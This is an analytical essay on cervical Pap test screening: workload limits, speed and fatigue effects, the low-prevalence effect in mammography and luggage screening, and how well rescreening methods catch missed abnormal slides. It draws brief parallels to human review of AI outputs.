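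A Sydney trial is usually cited as evidence that reading faster does not make readers miss more. In *A three-armed trial of the ThinPrep Imaging System* (Roberts, Thurloe and colleagues, 2007), readers were 27% more productive with the machine, with no significant loss of sensitivity for high-grade disease. But sensitivity was 81.1% with the machine and 86.8% without it. That 5.7-point gap is almost as large as the one in Manchester, so the trial is weak evidence that sensitivity did not fall. Elsheikh and colleagues add that most of the trial's false negatives happened because the reader failed to notice abnormal changes in the fields the machine had selected.

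In another Australian study, machine-assisted readings classified 7.4% of samples as abnormal, compared with 6% for conventional cytology, according to Patient Care's *Computerized Cytology Tops Conventional in Detecting Cervical Abnormalities*. They also detected more lesions of at least the mildest grade (2.8% against 2.0%). But the two groups of slides also differed in how the laboratory had prepared the cells.

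The largest and most recent study also found no sign that readers missed more. In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined 512,177 Pap tests at a Dallas laboratory that switched in August 2024 to a digital system with an AI algorithm. The system photographs the slide and shows the reader a gallery of the cells most likely to matter. Cases per reader rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day, and the share with an abnormal result rose from 4.9% to 6.4%.

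That share should have fallen if more slides always meant more misses. The AI system presumably did some of the searching, which would give readers more time to judge what it found. But the study didn't check the results against biopsies, so some of the extra findings may have been false alarms. The largest increase was in the mildest, most doubtful category, and Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge that people learning a new system may have reported more of these. The four readers whose speed increased most had started only that January and would probably have got faster anyway. One of the study's authors works for Hologic, which makes the system.

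### Seconds per field

Elsheikh worked out how much time the federal maximum of 200 machine-assisted slides leaves for looking at cells. An eight-hour day allows 144 seconds a slide. Handling and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds, and checking the patient's details and entering the result on the computer takes another 43.

144 − 48 − 43 = 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field

| Slides in eight hours | Seconds for all 22 fields | Seconds per field |
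|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53 | 2.4 |
| 150 | 101 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 197 | 9.0 |

Halving the number of slides nearly quadruples the time per field, because the other work still takes 91 seconds per slide. This result depends on counting the computer work, which the trials behind the FDA's approval left out. Without the computer work, a person reading 200 slides would have a little over four seconds per field.

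In 2016, Renshaw and colleagues timed 11 cytotechnologists on 550 ordinary slides. The readers spent 95 seconds on each slide's fields, or about 4.3 seconds per field. A slide that didn't need a full review took 3.0 minutes in total, while the limit allows 2.4. At 3.0 minutes per slide, a person would finish 160 slides in eight hours. In a second part of the study, ten people each read the same 20 slides. Times were about a minute longer, and practically every slide without a full review took more than 2.4 minutes. Someone who reads 200 slides a day must therefore be much faster than these readers or be skipping part of the work.

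Readers in the Indianapolis experiment never came close to 200 slides, but their fastest pace was near the legal maximum for their mix of slides. A slide that gets a full review counts as three times as much work as one that doesn't. Because 20.1% of the slides got a full review, the law would have allowed an average as short as about 3.4 minutes a slide, and the readers took 3.7. If their accuracy did fall, it fell at a pace that federal rules allow.

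### What the profession recommended

The American Society of Cytopathology set up a task force on the subject in 2009, with Elsheikh as chair and Renshaw and Moriarty among its members. It published its recommendations in September 2011, and Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues (2013), in *American society of cytopathology workload recommendations for automated pap test screening*, later set them out in full. They called the federal limits "extremely high". Their main proposals for machine-assisted reading were:

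- A laboratory's cytotechnologists should average no more than 70 slides a day, using the federal method of counting.
- Nobody should screen Pap tests for more than seven hours in 24.
- An eight-hour shift should include two paid breaks of 15 minutes and half an hour for lunch.
- At least 15% of slides should get a full manual review, or twice the share of slides that are abnormal if that is higher.

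The task force also asked researchers to measure full working days instead of extrapolating from shorter ones. Its recommendations have no legal force, but several major professional societies endorsed them.

The recommended average of 70 allows 100 actual slides if a fifth of them need a full review, as Elsheikh notes. Counted the same way, the three Indianapolis readers had workloads of about 66 at their usual pace and 83 at their fastest, so the recommended average is slightly above the pace they found comfortable. The workload studies counted every slide as one, so those 100 slides are also well above the 70 at which Renshaw and Elsheikh thought sensitivity begins to fall. The recommended figure is an average for a whole laboratory, so some people could still read far more.

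Even so, it would have made some laboratories slow down. The task force's presentation includes a survey of 31 laboratories, in which 42% of those outside hospitals and none of those in hospitals averaged more than 100 slides a day. Few large commercial laboratories replied, so the true share may have been higher.

The minimum for full reviews is harder to defend as a safeguard. Elsheikh and colleagues argued for it partly because the reader who cut full reviews least also had the smallest fall in abnormal findings. The other two readers don't fit that pattern, because the one who cut full reviews most had only half the relative fall of the third. A reader normally does a full review after noticing something in the selected fields, so a low rate of full reviews may be a result of hurried looking more than a cause of misses. A reader who is short of the minimum can also reach it by fully reviewing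 slides that don't need it. A sudden drop in the rate is still worth investigating, since the laboratory can see it before anyone finds a miss.

In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to federal advisers, the cytology consultant Gill (2012) welcomed almost any lower limit but warned that changing the number would not be enough. Gill pointed out that laboratories have no standard way of screening a slide and disagree about what counts as screening time. Some directors think the limit should be higher. Bredt told Paxton that they believe certain cytotechnologists perform well, and perhaps even better, when they screen more than 100 slides a day, because they get into a rhythm. None of the experiments supports this, but with only six readers they could easily have missed an unusual person.

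### Speed or tiredness?

A daily maximum makes most sense if people get worse as the day goes on. The two experiments provide almost no evidence of that, because they changed the pace and not the length of the day. In Indianapolis, the readers' screening time fell from 7.3 to 6.7 hours a day, partly because they ran out of slides, although the paper's figures for slides per day and minutes per slide imply that it stayed at about 7.3 hours. Either way, longer hours can't explain the fall in abnormal findings.

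Fast work can still be more tiring than slow work of the same length. The three readers said they felt "mentally abused", needed frequent rests and became unfriendly to their colleagues. By the last phase they had also been hurrying for at least three weeks. Some of the loss may therefore have come from exhaustion that the speed caused, and the experiment cannot separate this from the direct effect of speed.

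The most direct study of tiredness is *Does the time of day or weekday affect screening accuracy?* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010). It followed four cytotechnologists for eight months, according to *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* (Lane, 2011). Two of the four found significantly fewer abnormal cases in the afternoon than in the morning, and both also read faster then. A third reported fewer ASC cases in the morning but made up for it with more low-grade lesions, which looks like a shift in how that person classified cells.

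The four readers shared no weekday pattern either. Three of them found significantly less on one day than on another, but the low day was Monday for one and Friday for the other two. Five weekdays make ten pairs to compare for each reader, so we would expect an occasional significant difference by chance.

The two afternoon slumps fit either explanation. People may miss more after lunch because they are hurrying to finish their remaining slides. Or they may miss more because they are tired, and hurry because they want to be done. To tell the two explanations apart, a laboratory would have to hold the pace steady and compare the first hours with the last, or vary the pace at the same time of day.

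The task force's seven-hour limit is therefore supported by less evidence than its limit on slides. Elsheikh states that most cytotechnologists perform worse after four hours, citing British guidance, a Canadian working group and one of the 2010 studies. If that study is the time-of-day study, it found this decline in only two of four people. The trials that led the FDA to approve the two machines don't support the seven-hour limit, because nobody in the FocalPoint trial screened for more than five hours a day.

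Physical discomfort is another reason to give people breaks. Thompson and Mason (2004), in *How Many Slides?*, surveyed 244 American cytotechnologists, who read an average of 55 slides a day, and 85% reported muscle or joint discomfort. The survey did not measure accuracy. Thompson and Mason cite a British study for the claim that discomfort harms concentration, but the correlation they quote is −0.02, practically zero. A correlation that small would need a sample of more than 16,000 people to be significant at the level they report, so the figure may be a misprint.

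Current evidence makes a moderately good case for limiting how fast people read. Six readers in two laboratories reported fewer abnormalities when they sped up, and the three in Indianapolis could describe the checks they had dropped. The size of the effect is uncertain, especially for serious lesions, and it may differ with newer machines. The case for limiting how long people read rests mainly on comfort and on research into other kinds of work. There is little evidence from cytology that a laboratory would miss fewer lesions per slide if it cut the working day from eight hours to six but kept the same number of slides per hour.

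## Are errors missed because reviewers are tired or because errors are rare?

Research on mammograms and airport luggage suggests that rarity is an important cause of missed errors. The evidence for tiredness is weaker, at least for sessions of an hour or two, and almost nobody has measured what happens over a whole working day.

### Two explanations

People detect less the longer they work on a monotonous task, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, trace the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They too got worse after half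 an hour, which led to a recommendation that such shifts last no more than 30 minutes. European airport rules still require people who screen luggage X-rays to take a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice each jump, so a brief lapse of attention could make them miss one. Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that in medical screening the image stays in view until the reader moves on. Most AI outputs also stay in view until the reviewer moves on.

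The low-prevalence effect occurs even when people can look for as long as they like. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and others, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%, as Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Wolfe and Van Wert later attributed such results to people demanding more evidence before they report a target and stopping their search sooner. Eye tracking supports the second explanation, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

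Psychologists call the first change a shift in criterion, and it is often reasonable. Suppose a certain kind of smudge is ten times as common in faulty items as in sound ones. If half of all items are faulty, an item with the smudge has a 91% chance of being faulty. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is much lower:

odds = 10 × 1/99 ≈ 0.10, or a probability of about 9%

A reader who flags only probable cancers would flag the smudge in the first case and pass it in the second. But a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test, so a 9% chance of cancer is well worth reporting.

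Some misses are slips of the hand, because people who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times tend to press it again too quickly. Chen and Howe (2016) explain in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their answers removes this problem in easy searches. In harder searches, people still miss rare targets.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms into a hospital's routine screening work over nine months, under invented names. Fifty contained cancer, and the other 50 came from women who had stayed cancer-free for at least two years. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but never reported recognising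 a test case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. Fifty cancers is a small sample, so the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%, though even the low end is above 12%. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

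A stricter criterion doesn't seem to explain the whole result. Signal detection theory separates the criterion from d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell faulty items from sound ones:

d′ = z(share of faulty items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The published rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If the criterion alone had changed, the false alarm rate in the clinic should have been about 10%, but it was 20%. So the radiologists also seem to have been worse at telling cancer from normal tissue in the clinic, perhaps because they stopped searching sooner. Chen and Howe also conclude from these data that low prevalence appears to reduce d′.

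Evans and colleagues admit that their experiment has a confound, because the readings with rare cancers took place in a clinic and the others in a laboratory. They saw no way to avoid this. Radiologists in a clinic would notice immediately if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with rare cancers would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real. Time is a more plausible explanation, but the paper gives no clinic reading times to compare with the roughly 1.8 minutes per case in the laboratory. Tiredness from a long session probably doesn't explain the gap, because the laboratory readers missed fewer cancers even though they read 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours.

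An earlier experiment by Evans, Wolfe and others (2011) largely avoids the confound, because the cytologists judged photographs of cells in both conditions. Abnormal cells appeared in half of the photographs in one condition and in only 2% or 5% in the other. A group in Boston rated each photograph on a four-point scale, while a group in South Wales also marked where the abnormality was.

| Abnormal photographs missed | Half abnormal | 2% or 5% abnormal |
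|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17% | 30% |
| South Wales | 27% | 42% |

The two groups saw different photographs, so their scores can't be compared, but misses rose by more than half in both. A photograph requires little of the searching that a whole slide does, so the effect on ordinary Pap smears may be larger or smaller. The result is still a good reason to distrust the federal skills test for cytotechnologists, because abnormal slides are far more common in the test than in daily work.

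Wolfe suggests that about half of the cancers radiologists miss in breast screening may be missed because cancer is rare. This is a rough guess based mainly on the mammography experiment, and it assumes that rarity caused the whole gap between clinic and laboratory.

### Do readers get worse during a session?

English breast screening provided a much larger test of the vigilance decrement. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 40. If both read a batch in the same order and become less alert, two tired readers examine the last mammograms. In the CO-OPS trial, software reversed the order for one reader in a random half of the batches, so that at least one reader should have been fresh for every woman. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for 360 readers and 1,194,147 women.

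Reversing the order made no difference to how often screening found cancer, which was in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. Individual readers didn't find significantly fewer cancers towards the end of a batch. They recalled fewer women for further tests as the batch went on, from 6.4% of those who came first to 4.6% of those who came 40th, but most of the women spared those tests did not have cancer.

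This is strong evidence against a large vigilance decrement within a batch, but a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes. The trial didn't record how many hours readers worked, how many breaks they took or how tired they felt. In a rough comparison across both arms of the trial, screening found cancer in 0.85% of women whether both readers were on their first batch of the day or both were on a later one. However, the typical reader examined only two batches a day, and a second reader can make up for a colleague's lapses. The trial therefore can't show whether someone in their seventh hour of reading misses more.

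In 2024 Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same data to study readers as they assessed up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes most readers over two hours. By the 200th woman, the recall rate had fallen from 4.7% to 3.2% and the time per woman from 74 seconds to 55. The paper reports no significant change in sensitivity and recommends letting readers choose their own breaks instead of limiting their continuous viewing time.

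The result is less reassuring than it sounds. The estimated odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women read, which adds up over 200 women:

0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92

That is a fall of about 8%, with a published margin of error from a fall of 21% to a rise of 3%. Over the first 100 women, the estimated fall is about 4%. This is close to the result of a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, although the paper contrasts the two. Readers in Norway found 5% fewer cancers over their first 100 cases, a small but statistically significant fall. Recalls also fell by 21% over 100 women in England, and false alarms fell by 19% in Norway. The simplest interpretation is that readers in both countries missed a few more cancers but avoided a much larger number of false alarms. However, the Norwegian study could not rule out that radiologists had put difficult cases aside for later.

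Taylor-Phillips and colleagues doubt that tiredness explains this pattern. They suggest that readers become stricter about whom they recall and stop searching sooner as a session goes on, just as people do when targets are rare, perhaps because seeing many normal mammograms in a row reminds them how unlikely cancer is. If so, a break may help by partly undoing that change as well as by letting readers rest. The recall rate was about 5% at the start of the working day and averaged 4.7% when readers resumed after breaks of 20 minutes or more.

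Mammogram readers could also stop when they felt tired, so these data are a poor guide to jobs where an employer sets the pace. The 2024 paper describes a closer comparison, a study of 22 airport screeners. Screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes at a time. But detection seemed to fall over time when bags arrived quickly. Tiredness and speed may therefore worsen each other's effects, as the three cytotechnologists in Indianapolis also suggested when they described their fastest weeks.

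### Making faults less rare

If reviewers miss errors because they expect so few, a supervisor can show them more. The supervisor can mix seeded items, which contain planted errors, into a reviewer's normal work, or use a burst, which is a short block with many errors and usually feedback after each answer.

Wolfe and others tested bursts of frequent targets in a simulated luggage check. People searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. Among these, the researchers placed ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained a target, and told people whether they had answered correctly. According to Chen and Howe, people missed targets no more often in the ordinary bags than in the blocks. False alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so people had become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one.

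*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only this method, out of seven in that research, helped people find rare targets. Making people answer more slowly or having two people search together did not help. The evidence on second readers is mixed, though, because Kunar cites a later experiment in which a second reader reduced misses, whether the two worked together or separately.

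The extra targets also have to resemble the rare ones. When people searched for any kind of tool, frequent examples of one tool helped them find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find rare guns. Seeding AI outputs with familiar kinds of error may therefore do little to help reviewers notice unfamiliar kinds.

Bursts have also shown some promise with newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which these screeners checked five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice could explain some of this, since the fifth set came last. Chen and Howe add that d′ improved in this experiment,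 but that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

Airports already add simulated threats to screeners' normal work, but screeners still missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives in an undercover test that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite. Although these misses may have had other causes, they suggest that routinely adding simulated threats is not enough.

Chen and Howe tested much heavier seeding as a replacement for double reading. In their simulated breast screening, each person read half as many real images as under double reading and used the saved time to read seeded ones. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the seeded images and got feedback on them. In the more realistic of two experiments, they found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20% and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe advised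 against a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students, and double reading is a demanding comparison, so seeding could still help where each item gets only one reader.

Changing what reviewers expect requires many seeded items. If a share *p* of real items is faulty and the supervisor wants reviewers to see a share *q*, the number of faulty items to add per real item is:

(*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

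The table applies this to work in which 1% of real items are faulty, and adds the miss rates from Wolfe's original laboratory experiment.

| Share of faulty items reviewers see | Seeded items per 100 real ones | Targets missed in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 30% |
| 10% | 10 | 16% |
| 50% | 98 | 7% |

Seeding enough errors to raise the error rate from 1% to 10% looks like the best trade-off, since it adds a tenth to the workload and might roughly halve the misses. This assumes that the laboratory results carry over and that reviewers can't tell seeded items from real ones. It also doesn't account for false alarms.

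Measuring how many errors reviewers miss takes far fewer seeded items than changing how often they expect errors. Evans and colleagues propose their method for auditing radiologists, and it suits that purpose because 100 cases over nine months were too few to change what the radiologists expected. Koss complained that cytotechnologists learned to recognise planted slides, but digital images with invented patient details seem easier to disguise.

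### What a workload limit can change

A workload limit can reduce tiredness and haste, but it doesn't make faults any more common. Even a minimum time per item may not help reviewers catch rare faults, because people who had to answer more slowly still missed them.

Rarity also becomes a bigger problem as AI systems improve. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and reviewers miss faults at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. If 100 outputs are faulty, reviewers miss 16 of them. If a better system produces only 10 faulty outputs, they miss 3. The better system is safer overall, but its reviewers catch 70% of the faults instead of 84%.

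## How many missed cases does routine rescreening find?

US law requires laboratories to reread at least a random tenth of the slides that the first reader passed as normal. Rereading a tenth finds roughly 3% of the abnormal slides that the first reader missed. Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 slides, 500 of them abnormal, and the first reader catches 80% of the abnormal slides, or 400. Leaving false alarms aside, the first reader passes the other 9,600 slides as normal, and 100 of those are abnormal.

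A 10% sample contains 960 slides and about ten of the misses. If the second reader catches 27% of those ten, the laboratory finds 2.7 more cases on average, and its overall sensitivity rises from 80% to about 80.5%.

The laboratory may also use these finds to estimate its false-negative rate. It reread a tenth of the negatives, so it multiplies by ten:

estimated misses = 2.7 × 10 = 27

estimated false-negative rate = 27 ÷ (27 + 400) ≈ 6%

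The true rate is 20%. The estimate is wrong because it assumes that the second reader misses nothing.

Official guidance also assumes that rescreening finds every missed case. The CDC's 1997 *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* gives the example of a laboratory that detects 20 abnormal slides in 1,000, rereads all 980 negatives and finds five more. The CDC calculates the laboratory's false-negative rate as 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. But if the second reader caught only 27% of the missed slides, the laboratory probably missed 18 or 19, and its true false-negative rate was about 48%.

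The CDC also puts the lowest achievable rate for reading by hand at about 5%. Gill calls this figure potentially dangerous because laboratories of very different quality can all report it. The table applies the CDC's formula to Gill's three examples, for laboratories that reread all their negatives.

| First reader's sensitivity | Second reader's sensitivity | True false-negative rate | Rate the laboratory calculates |
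|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 30% | 5.1% |

The laboratory with the worst first reader calculates the lowest rate.

Records for individuals are even less informative. Gill mentions a laboratory that found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists among 200,000 slides in three months. Gill describes all 200,000 as reread, but that is about 50 per person per working day, which looks more like the number they had screened. If the laboratory reread a tenth of the negatives and every cytotechnologist missed a fifth of the abnormal slides, about 28 of the 65 would still, by chance, have no errors found.

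### How much a second reader catches

The 27% figure comes from a trial of AutoPap, an early machine for analysing slides. In 1997, laboratories could use it only to recheck smears that people had called negative, according to CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*. In *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001) analysed the trial's 25,124 slides and counted any abnormality, including odd-looking cells of uncertain significance.

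| | Rereading by people | Rereading with AutoPap |
|---|---|---|
| Misses that the rereading also missed | 73% | 34% |
| Misses found | 11 | 80 |
| Fall in the laboratory's false-negative rate | Less than 1 point | 5.7 points |

According to the paper's conclusion, AutoPap cut the rate by more than 25%. The 5.7 and 25% figures agree if the first is in percentage points and the second is relative, since 5.7 points is about a quarter of a rate slightly above 20%.

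The counts of 11 and 80 overstate how much better AutoPap was than people at spotting abnormalities. Finding 11 at a sensitivity of 27% implies that the people had about 41 misses to find, while finding 80 at 66% implies that AutoPap had about 121. So AutoPap caught about two and a half times as large a share, and the rest of its advantage came from having three times as many misses to find.

The estimate of the second readers' sensitivity also rests on only eleven finds, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 42%. Even at 42%, rescreening a 10% sample would find only four of the 100 misses in the example. When the trial counted only definite lesions, people found none of the misses and AutoPap missed 58.8% of them, though few of the reread slides had such lesions.

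### Why published error rates differ so much

Published false-negative rates ranged from less than 1% to 93%, according to CDC's 1997 *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*. Much of this range exists because researchers used the same name for different measures. Some divided the misses by all the negative slides they reread, and others by all the abnormal slides. The highest figures come from old slides of women who were later found to have a serious lesion, which are far from a random sample.

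The rate also depends on what counts as a missed case. One independent laboratory reread 3,477 consecutive negative slides and found a definite precancerous lesion or worse in 0.4% of them. Including odd-looking cells raised the figure to 2.4%.

These are some of the random and consecutive samples in the CDC's table:

| Sample of negative slides | What counted as a miss | Share of reread slides | False-negative rate |
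|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory, 2,124 random slides | Odd-looking cells or worse | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Independent laboratory, at least a million random slides over 15 years | Odd-looking cells or worse | 0.3–0.7% | 4–11% |
| State laboratory, random slides from one year | Odd-looking cells or worse | 0.7% | 9–11.7% |
| Two university medical centres, 19,474 consecutive slides | Definite lesion or worse | 2.0% | 30% |

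The 1.6% in the first row depends on about four slides. The 30% in the last row is striking because that study used a stricter definition of a miss, which would normally produce a lower rate. The study tested whether laboratories agreed with each other, so the rereaders may have had less reason to confirm the original verdict.

None of these rates counts the cases that the second reader also missed. If the independent laboratory's rereaders caught 27% of the misses, its true rate was about 13% to 31%, rather than 4% to 11%.

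Rereading many more slides doesn't solve this problem. In 1993, after federal inspectors found serious deficiencies in a Rhode Island hospital's laboratory, the hospital temporarily closed it and arranged for a review of almost 30,000 slides. The review found that the laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases, which the CDC cites as evidence that rereading everything is rarely productive. But the other 0.6% is about 180 slides, and the laboratory in the 10,000-slide example would also score about 99%.

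### Why the second reader does worse than the first

In the AutoPap trial, second readers missed abnormal slides more than three times as often as first readers did. One likely reason is that the first reader had already removed the easy slides. Suppose 75 of every 100 abnormal slides are obvious and every reader catches them. The other 25 have only a few abnormal cells, or blood hides the cells, and any reader has a one-in-five chance of catching each slide.

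The first reader catches all 75 easy abnormal slides and 5 of the 25 difficult ones, a sensitivity of 80%. The 20 missed slides are all difficult, so a second reader with the same skill and effort catches a fifth of them, or four, a sensitivity of 20%.

The second reader is probably more likely to miss an abnormal slide, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In the 10,000-slide example, abnormal slides make up 5% of the first reader's work but only 1% of the second reader's. The second reader also knows that a colleague has already passed every slide. Gill argues that laboratories have little incentive to reread well, because finding few errors makes them look good.

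The trial can't show how much each of these causes contributes. Blind rereading with flagged slides mixed in would also make abnormal slides less rare, but it would not make the difficult slides easier to read.

### A quick second look at every slide

A laboratory can use rapid review, in which someone looks at every negative slide for about a minute, instead of fully rereading a tenth of them. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh cervical screening programme, reports that every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England already used rapid review when the programme began in 1999. At least two laboratories mixed in known abnormal slides to test whether the rapid reviewers would notice them.

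Arbyn and Schenck's *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* combined the results of 14 studies. Rapid review found an abnormality in 0.18% of the slides, or 18 in 10,000. Full rereading of a 10% sample would find 4.7 times fewer, or about four, which is close to the worked example. It would find 7.9 times fewer high-grade lesions. Rapid review finds more because it covers ten times as many slides, although a full reading catches about twice as many abnormalities per slide.

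In the 10,000-slide example, rapid review would find about 17 of the 100 misses and raise sensitivity from 80% to about 83.5%. That is much better than 80.5%, but about 83 women would still have a false negative result. Finding those 17 would require rechecking nearly 200 slides, because only about 9% of the slides that quick readers flag are abnormal.

Arbyn and Schenck took their figures for full rereading from seven papers with historical data. Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, compared rapid review and full rereading directly at a public laboratory in São Paulo. Rapid review of 3,067 negative samples found 77 abnormal ones, and full rereading of 370 of the samples found 22.

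Rapid review found five cases of HSIL, the advanced precancerous change, and full rereading of 370 samples found four. If those samples were typical, the whole set contained about 33 cases, and rapid review missed most of them. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the pooled studies suggest the opposite, but one minute may be too short to detect some serious lesions.

Rapid review also takes longer than a minute per slide. Utagawa and colleagues timed it at 1.5 to 4.25 minutes, including changing the slide and recording the result. At that pace, 10,000 slides would take 250 to 700 hours, while fully rereading 1,000 slides at five to ten minutes each would take 83 to 167. Arbyn and Schenck's conclusion that rapid review is more cost-effective therefore depends heavily on how quickly people do it.

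Utagawa and colleagues also object to the 10% sample on ethical grounds, asking why only a tenth of women should receive this level of care. The objection is fair if rescreening is meant to protect patients, but weaker if it is meant to measure the laboratory's performance. The 10% sample also measures performance poorly.

### A quick look before the first full reading

In rapid prescreening, the quick review comes before the full one, so the quick reviewer sees both obvious and difficult abnormalities at their normal frequency and has no earlier result to defer to.

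Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, describe a quick reading of 51,792 routine slides before the full reading at McGill University's hospitals in Montreal. Quick readers spent 45 to 90 seconds on each slide and recorded their verdicts on a separate worksheet, without marking the slide. A different person then read the slide in full without knowing the quick reader's verdict. If the quick reader had flagged a slide and the full reader had not, the quick reader went back and marked the suspicious cells, and a pathologist decided.

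This procedure also measures the quick reader's own sensitivity. In the 10,000-slide example, suppose the quick reader flags 60% of all abnormal slides, which is 240 of the 400 that the full reader catches and 60 of the 100 that the full reader misses. The laboratory now knows of 460 abnormal slides and can calculate:

full reader's apparent false-negative rate = 60 ÷ 460 ≈ 13%

quick reader's apparent sensitivity = 300 ÷ 460 ≈ 65%

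corrected false-negative rate = 13% × 100 ÷ 65 = 20%

This is the true rate. The calculation amounts to asking what share of the quick reader's 300 finds the full reader missed.

The correction assumes that the quick reader is as likely to catch a slide the full reader missed as any other abnormal slide. If the missed slides are harder for everyone and the quick reader catches only 30 of the 100, the corrected rate is 11%. Prescreening therefore probably still makes laboratories look somewhat better than they are.

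Even so, its results are more believable. According to Renshaw and colleagues, most laboratories that measure their own sensitivity by rescreening report figures well above 95%, while large blinded studies find about 80%. At McGill, prescreening gave a sensitivity of 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual sensitivities ranged from 64% to 100%, although at least one person's record covered only 281 slides, or about nine abnormal ones at McGill's average rate.

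Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, compared three methods for a year on 6,135 smears from a community clinic.

| Method | Misses found | Time relative to the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full rereading of a random 10% of negatives | 7 | 1 |
| Rereading negatives from women at higher risk | 32 | 2 |
| Rapid prescreening of all smears | 132 | 2 |

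Routine reading had a sensitivity of 71.3%, and adding prescreening raised it to 92.2%. These percentages imply about 630 abnormal smears, of which routine reading missed about 180. Per hour of work, prescreening found more than nine times as many misses as the random sample did. About a third of the abnormalities the quick readers reported were false alarms.

Gill doubts that any rapid method brings measurable and lasting improvement. This clinic's result is hard to reconcile with that view, but routine reading there missed many cases. A laboratory that already catches 90% of cases would gain less from the same effort.

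An easier way to find weak readers is to look at how often each one reports anything abnormal. Renshaw and colleagues found that this rate tracked sensitivity closely in McGill's first eight months (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect) but only loosely in the next eight (0.28). The correlation disappeared among 11 readers whom they selected to bring overall sensitivity up to 95%, partly because excluding weak readers left little difference to detect. A low rate is a reason to check someone's work, but a normal rate is poor evidence that the work is good.

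### Rereading slides that are more likely to be abnormal

Laboratories can also reread the slides most likely to contain a miss. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) describes a trial of this with slides from 11 clinical sources. The researchers reread every negative from sources where more than 20% of slides were abnormal, and 5% of the negatives from the rest. They found a false-negative fraction of 5.9%, compared with 3% when they reread a random tenth. How efficient the method is depends on how many slides came from the high-risk sources.

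US laboratories make limited use of rescreening aimed at high-risk cases. *Prospective and Retrospective Review of Gynecologic Cytopathology* (Neal, Brainard and colleagues, 2013) reports on a survey that 541 laboratories answered. Although 85% reread more than the required 10%, 72% said that high-risk cases made up less than 20% of what they reread. A conference of specialists recommended rereading as many high-risk cases as possible, including every negative slide from a woman known to have a high-risk type of HPV.

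Laboratories also disagree about who is at high risk. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports that 78.5% of 492 laboratories counted women with an untreated abnormal smear in the previous year as high risk, but only 67.3% counted women with a recent abnormal biopsy.

A high yield can also be misleading. In *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, Narkcham, Mody and colleagues (2021) studied 2,812 negative slides from women who had HPV and later had a biopsy. Second readers changed 530 of them, or 18.8%, to abnormal. That is about a hundred times the yield of rapid review, yet the researchers call the procedure low-yield.

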